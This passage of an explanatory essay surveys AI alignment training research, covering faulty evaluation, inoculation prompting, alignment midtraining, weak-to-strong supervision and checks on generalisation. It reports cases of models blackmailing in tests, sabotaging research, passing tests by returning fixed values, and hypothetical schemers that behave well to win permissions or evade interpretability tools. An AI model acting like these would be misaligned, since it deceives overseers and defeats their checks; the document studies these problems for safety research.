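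Jacob Hilton has asked a related question about how much alignment data developers will need in the long run. If they need only a little, they can examine every example closely and perhaps consult the public about it. If they need a lot, they have to delegate the work, check its quality and guard against people who insert errors on purpose. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and telling a model to do what people intend takes little information if it already understands what they intend. But each reward carries little information. Systems trained from scratch have needed tens or hundreds of millions of samples to master simple video games, and specialised work may call for its own detailed feedback. Hilton left the question open, but thought developers might be willing to spend more than 1 percent of their training costs on alignment.

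### Wrong scores and missing situations

More data helps only if the scores are right. In *My understanding of the alignment problem* (2021), Dewey distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In "evaluation breakdown", a system's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to judge, so it can earn good scores by hiding bad results. In "high-level distribution shift", the scores are right but the broader situation changes, and the result is much like goal misgeneralisation. For example, the system might start committing fraud once it can get away with it, or keep maximising a company's profits during a national emergency.

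Ngo objected that "distribution shift" poorly describes the second danger. A system might stay in the same surroundings and become more intelligent until it realises it could turn against its developers. Dewey replied that either the system had already behaved badly in training and nobody noticed, or training hadn't included a similar enough situation. Ngo answered that by this definition any catastrophe counts as a shift, since none happened in training.

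Dewey's division is still useful for choosing a remedy. Wider training and continued feedback both address missing situations, but they don't repair a faulty evaluation and can spread its mistakes to more inputs. In November 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* judged that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly, so the problem of faulty evaluation had hardly arisen yet. It becomes more serious as systems take on work that their reviewers can't follow.

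### Situations that developers cannot create

Some situations can't be part of training. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely give a system a real chance to seize power to see whether it refuses. Other inputs are harmless but unavailable, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. Tasks that take months may yield a few examples but not enough for training. As systems become more capable, more situations give them dangerous options, so fewer are safe to test.

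Developers can use simulations instead, but a system that recognises a simulation may behave differently when the opportunity is real. Carlsmith replies that developers need good behaviour only on the dangerous inputs a system will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. They can also study similar changes on safe inputs. For example, they could give the coding assistant new permissions in a series of harmless test environments, predict what it will do each time, and look for the causes when a prediction fails. AI systems could help run far more of these experiments than researchers can manage with people. Engineers have succeeded at other projects without a full rehearsal, including the first moon landing.

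This is a good reply if the assistant isn't behaving well just to gain more permissions. Carlsmith treats preventing this deception as a separate step, and probably the hardest one. Even without deception, fifty changes of permission without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that fewer than about 6 percent of such changes go wrong. That estimate would apply to the dangerous change only if it resembles the safe ones. Developers would also need to understand why the assistant behaved well in those fifty cases before they could trust it with the real opportunity.

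## Shaping how a model generalises

Developers can't score a model's behaviour in every situation, and its behaviour in the rest depends on its inductive bias. They can partly influence this bias through the data they train the model on before reward training, how they word its training prompts, and whether they reward its reasons as well as its answers.

### Reward as a tool

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argues against a common plan for alignment. Developers would first write a reward function that captures what they want so well that a very capable system could safely maximise it, then train a system to pursue only that reward. Turner considers both steps extremely hard and unnecessary.

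Suppose developers want diamonds, and they reward a system according to how many diamonds an expert expects from each of its plans. A system that fully adopted this objective would look for plans that the expert rates highly, even if they produce no diamonds. Turner is 95 percent confident that objectives of this kind have flaws that a superintelligent system could exploit.

Turner instead sees reward as a tool for changing the network. Each reward slightly strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake, but rewarding them helps teach the dog to stand.

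If Turner is right, developers don't need to close the reward gap. The reward function could give a nonsensical score to a plan for a high-tech factory, as long as rewards had given the system good values before it began to plan factories. Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends isn't maximising the brain's reward signal, but past rewards helped form the loyalty that motivates the act.

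On this view, developers know even less about the result. A reward function that covers every input specifies what the system should do on each one, even if the system doesn't do it. Without one, developers have only a record of past rewards and a guess about the values those rewards will produce. The human example doesn't resolve this, because people have similar brains, and the same rewards might give a neural network quite different values. Turner accepts that the central difficulty is predicting and controlling how a system generalises.

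### Taking the bias from people

Which generalisation a network learns depends on its architecture and training method in ways that nobody fully understands. Paul Christiano has proposed a procedure, called learning the prior, in which people judge which generalisation to use. Beth Barnes later described a simplified version called imitative generalisation. It starts with labelled training examples and a set of new, unlabelled inputs.

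1. People, or a model that imitates them, propose a set of background assumptions, Z, in a form that people can understand.
2. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data.
3. People take Z as given, look at one training example at a time, and estimate the probability of its label.
4. A search finds the Z with the highest value of log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the training examples x and their labels y.
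5. People use the winning Z to label a random sample of the new inputs. A model trains on those labels and then labels the rest.

Models can learn to imitate the judgements in steps 2 and 3, so the search can cover far more examples than people could read. In step 5, the model trains on a random sample of the same inputs it will label, which is the favourable case for machine learning. Generalising from old inputs to new ones depends on how people apply Z.

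Take the program that sorts photographs into water birds and land birds, and suppose every water bird in the training set has water behind it. One candidate for Z describes water birds by their bills and webbed feet. Another defines a water bird as any bird with water behind it. People consider the first 1,000 times as plausible as the second. Feet are sometimes hidden, so people who use the first description give the correct label a probability of 0.97 on average, compared with 0.99 for people who use the second. (Treat these as the same for every photograph.)

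Over 100 photographs, the background rule fits better by a factor of (0.99/0.97)^100, or about 8. This is too small to overcome the factor of 1,000 favouring the description of bills and feet, so that description wins. People who use it will label a duck in a field as a water bird, and the model will learn from their labels. With more than about 340 photographs, the background rule would win, and people would need to propose a better Z, such as one that uses the background only when the feet are hidden.

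The main obstacle is the form of Z. To compete with a network trained directly on the data, Z may need to contain about as much information as the network's weights, and nobody could read a text that long. Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part does, but the notes might be wrong. If a part that responds to water were labelled "responds to webbed feet", the network would fit the training photographs equally well. People would have to notice from the network's structure that the label was implausible.

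People are also poor at judging the probability of many claims taken together. AI assistants could help, but people would need to be able to trust them. Even if all this worked, step 5 would control only average performance, so rare disastrous answers could still occur.

### Text about values and reasons

Developers of current models pass on human assumptions in a less exact way. They write down the values they want the model to have and train it on text about those values. Anthropic calls its document a constitution.

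Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, Claude falls back on what it learned from its initial training text. It may treat a fictional dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and act as AI characters often do in such stories. In a test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The team therefore generated documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, and trained models on them before conversational training. The stories didn't target the test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With a large set of these texts, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, although that stage also rewarded harmless behaviour.

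It also helped to include reasons in the example answers, which were acceptable responses to dilemmas much like the test. Misconduct fell from 15 percent to about 3 percent when these answers also discussed the ethics of the choice. A refusal without an explanation is consistent with many rules the model could learn, including "avoid situations that look like this test", and an explanation makes some of those rules less likely.

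Other experiments have been less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes the study by Korbak and colleagues in detail. Midtraining comes between the initial training on text and the later training on tasks. The team trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, and another copy on the same number about AI systems that choose badly. A third copy had no midtraining. The team then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

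On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. On most conversational tests, the copies that had read about good or bad AI systems scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. When the model acted as an agent, average scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI systems in them behaved.

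Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a case in which two motivations fit the training examples equally well. Their models assign trading crews to voyages in an invented world. They first trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which shares work out fairly and never mentions cost, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crews. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favoured the same crew.

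The researchers tested a 110-billion-parameter model on cases where the two motivations conflict. The version that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the version that had read about low prices chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. The training assignments fit both motivations equally well, so the documents determined which one the model followed. The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motivation, and the two rates fell to 13 and 46 percent. These few examples had more influence on the model than the documents, which contained about 190 million tokens.

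The charter also had clauses that the training assignments never tested. A model that had read the documents followed these clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that hadn't. For a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone apply them. This is a problem for developers who hope a description will cover behaviour they can't demonstrate. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the published ones.

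Differences in later training may explain much of the difference between these studies. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded behaviour consistent with the constitution, OpenAI's covered other subjects, and the 164 assignments rewarded the opposite of what the model had read. Text about values seems to help most when later rewards are consistent with it. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

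Developers can also reward the values they want in realistic situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that such training improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure from people or prompts.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

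A model sometimes learns a harmful behaviour along with a useful one from the same training data. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the harmful behaviour, and leave that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered other questions in Spanish and capitals too. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

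The rules "speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to" both fit the Spanish answers in the changed data. The model already follows the second rule, so it has little to learn from the Spanish. Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the network to change how it behaves in general.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" placed before them. The trained model still wrote insecure code, but the broader misconduct that such training can cause almost disappeared. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction matters.

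Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on solutions that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid code, but not to cheat.

Instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four experiments. But a small change in wording could make an instruction much less effective, as happened in an experiment on flattery when "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was replaced with "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Developers also need to know which behaviour they want to prevent. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that even when the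 behaviour was known, instructions often failed to produce bad advice or broader misconduct before training, possibly because the models refused.

The model may also learn a different condition from the one developers intended. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction in form, even if the prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, tended to reduce the problem but didn't remove it.

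An invented word might make a cleaner boundary, since it won't come up by accident. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which a new word marks a setting where AI systems may behave unsafely. They then trained it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with that word in the prompt. When the word was absent, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Broader misconduct fell from 41 to 17 percent. But ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, and the results didn't reliably hold for a smaller and a larger model. Prompts similar in meaning to the training prompts also brought back some of the misconduct.

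### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this case through weak-to-strong training, in which they train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. The stronger model may already have learned enough about the task to answer correctly where those labels are wrong.

Suppose the supervisor labels 100 examples and gets 80 right. A student that always gives the correct answer agrees with 80 of the labels, while a student that predicts the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, agrees with all 100. Training therefore favours the second student. To get the first, developers need a bias towards correct answers strong enough to outweigh 20 mismatches, or need to stop training before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. If the mistakes follow a simple pattern, such as a preference for longer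 answers, the student will learn them more easily.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes adding labels to training prompts that state how responses will be evaluated. This is meant to teach a model how its behaviour should change with the quality of the evaluation, so that it responds well to a label for stronger oversight than it had in training. Inoculation prompting tries to separate flawed feedback from later behaviour, whereas this method relies on the model extrapolating from that feedback. Two deliberately small experiments provide initial evidence that the labels can steer behaviour.

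### Rewarding reasons as well as outputs

In Shah's second pull-request scenario, an AI system writes useful code during training only to win its programmers' trust. A reward r(x, y) that depends on the input x and the code y gives this system the same score as an honest one. A reward r(x, y, z) that also depends on z, the system's reason for writing the code, can give the two systems different scores, so training can favour the honest one.

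Feedback on reasons still leaves some policies tied. By the same proof as before, a sufficiently varied set of policies includes one that has good reasons on every training input and bad reasons elsewhere. But such a policy has to change its reasons on new inputs. The system in Shah's scenario keeps the same plan throughout, so feedback on its reasons during training could expose it.

To give this feedback, developers need to know the real reasons for a model's answer. A written explanation is easy to get but may not describe them. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The explanations in Anthropic's training examples were written for users, so they didn't record the model's internal reasoning.

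If developers reward written reasoning, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour, and the developers could lose a useful way to detect problems. OpenAI accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected its ability to monitor them. The reviewer in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

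Tools that examine a network's internal activity might get closer to the real reasons, but training can undermine these tools too. Suppose one training run in ten produces a schemer, and a tool flags 90 percent of schemers and 5 percent of honest models. If developers discard every flagged model, only about 1.2 percent of the rest are schemers. If they instead train each flagged model until the tool stops flagging it, a schemer can pass by becoming honest or by reasoning in a way the tool misses. Developers would need a second tool, kept out of training, to tell which had happened.

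### Checking that the bias is the right one

Training scores can't show that a bias is right, and extra test examples may not either. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out that an influence-seeking model could do well on both the training and test examples and give bad answers only after its release.

Even without deception, a test can miss the condition that matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent with an added instruction to format its answers as Python strings. Similarly, Baines and colleagues had used 164 examples to turn a model towards low prices, yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed the charter.

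Kutasov and colleagues prefer training conversations that differ greatly from their tests, because an improvement on the tests is then better evidence that the model will behave well in other situations. Training on near-copies of a test can stop the bad behaviour on that test and make the remaining problem harder to detect. But even good results on a very different test don't show how the model will behave everywhere else. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new kinds of failure in simulated workplaces.

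Developers can also change what a model believes and see whether its behaviour changes, as OpenAI did with o3's beliefs about its graders. A model that values honesty for its own sake should behave the same way whatever it believes the graders reward. Testing it under only one set of beliefs could miss behaviour that depends on the grader.

Some checks don't require anyone to decide which behaviour is best. Baines and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on different documents, predicted that the models would choose different crews, and tested the prediction on cases outside the training examples. Developers could do the same with two versions of a constitution that differ in one clause. If behaviour changes as predicted across many kinds of new input, they have evidence that the text controls how the model generalises. To judge whether the clause itself leads to good decisions in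 situations its writers didn't foresee, someone would still have to look at examples of such situations.
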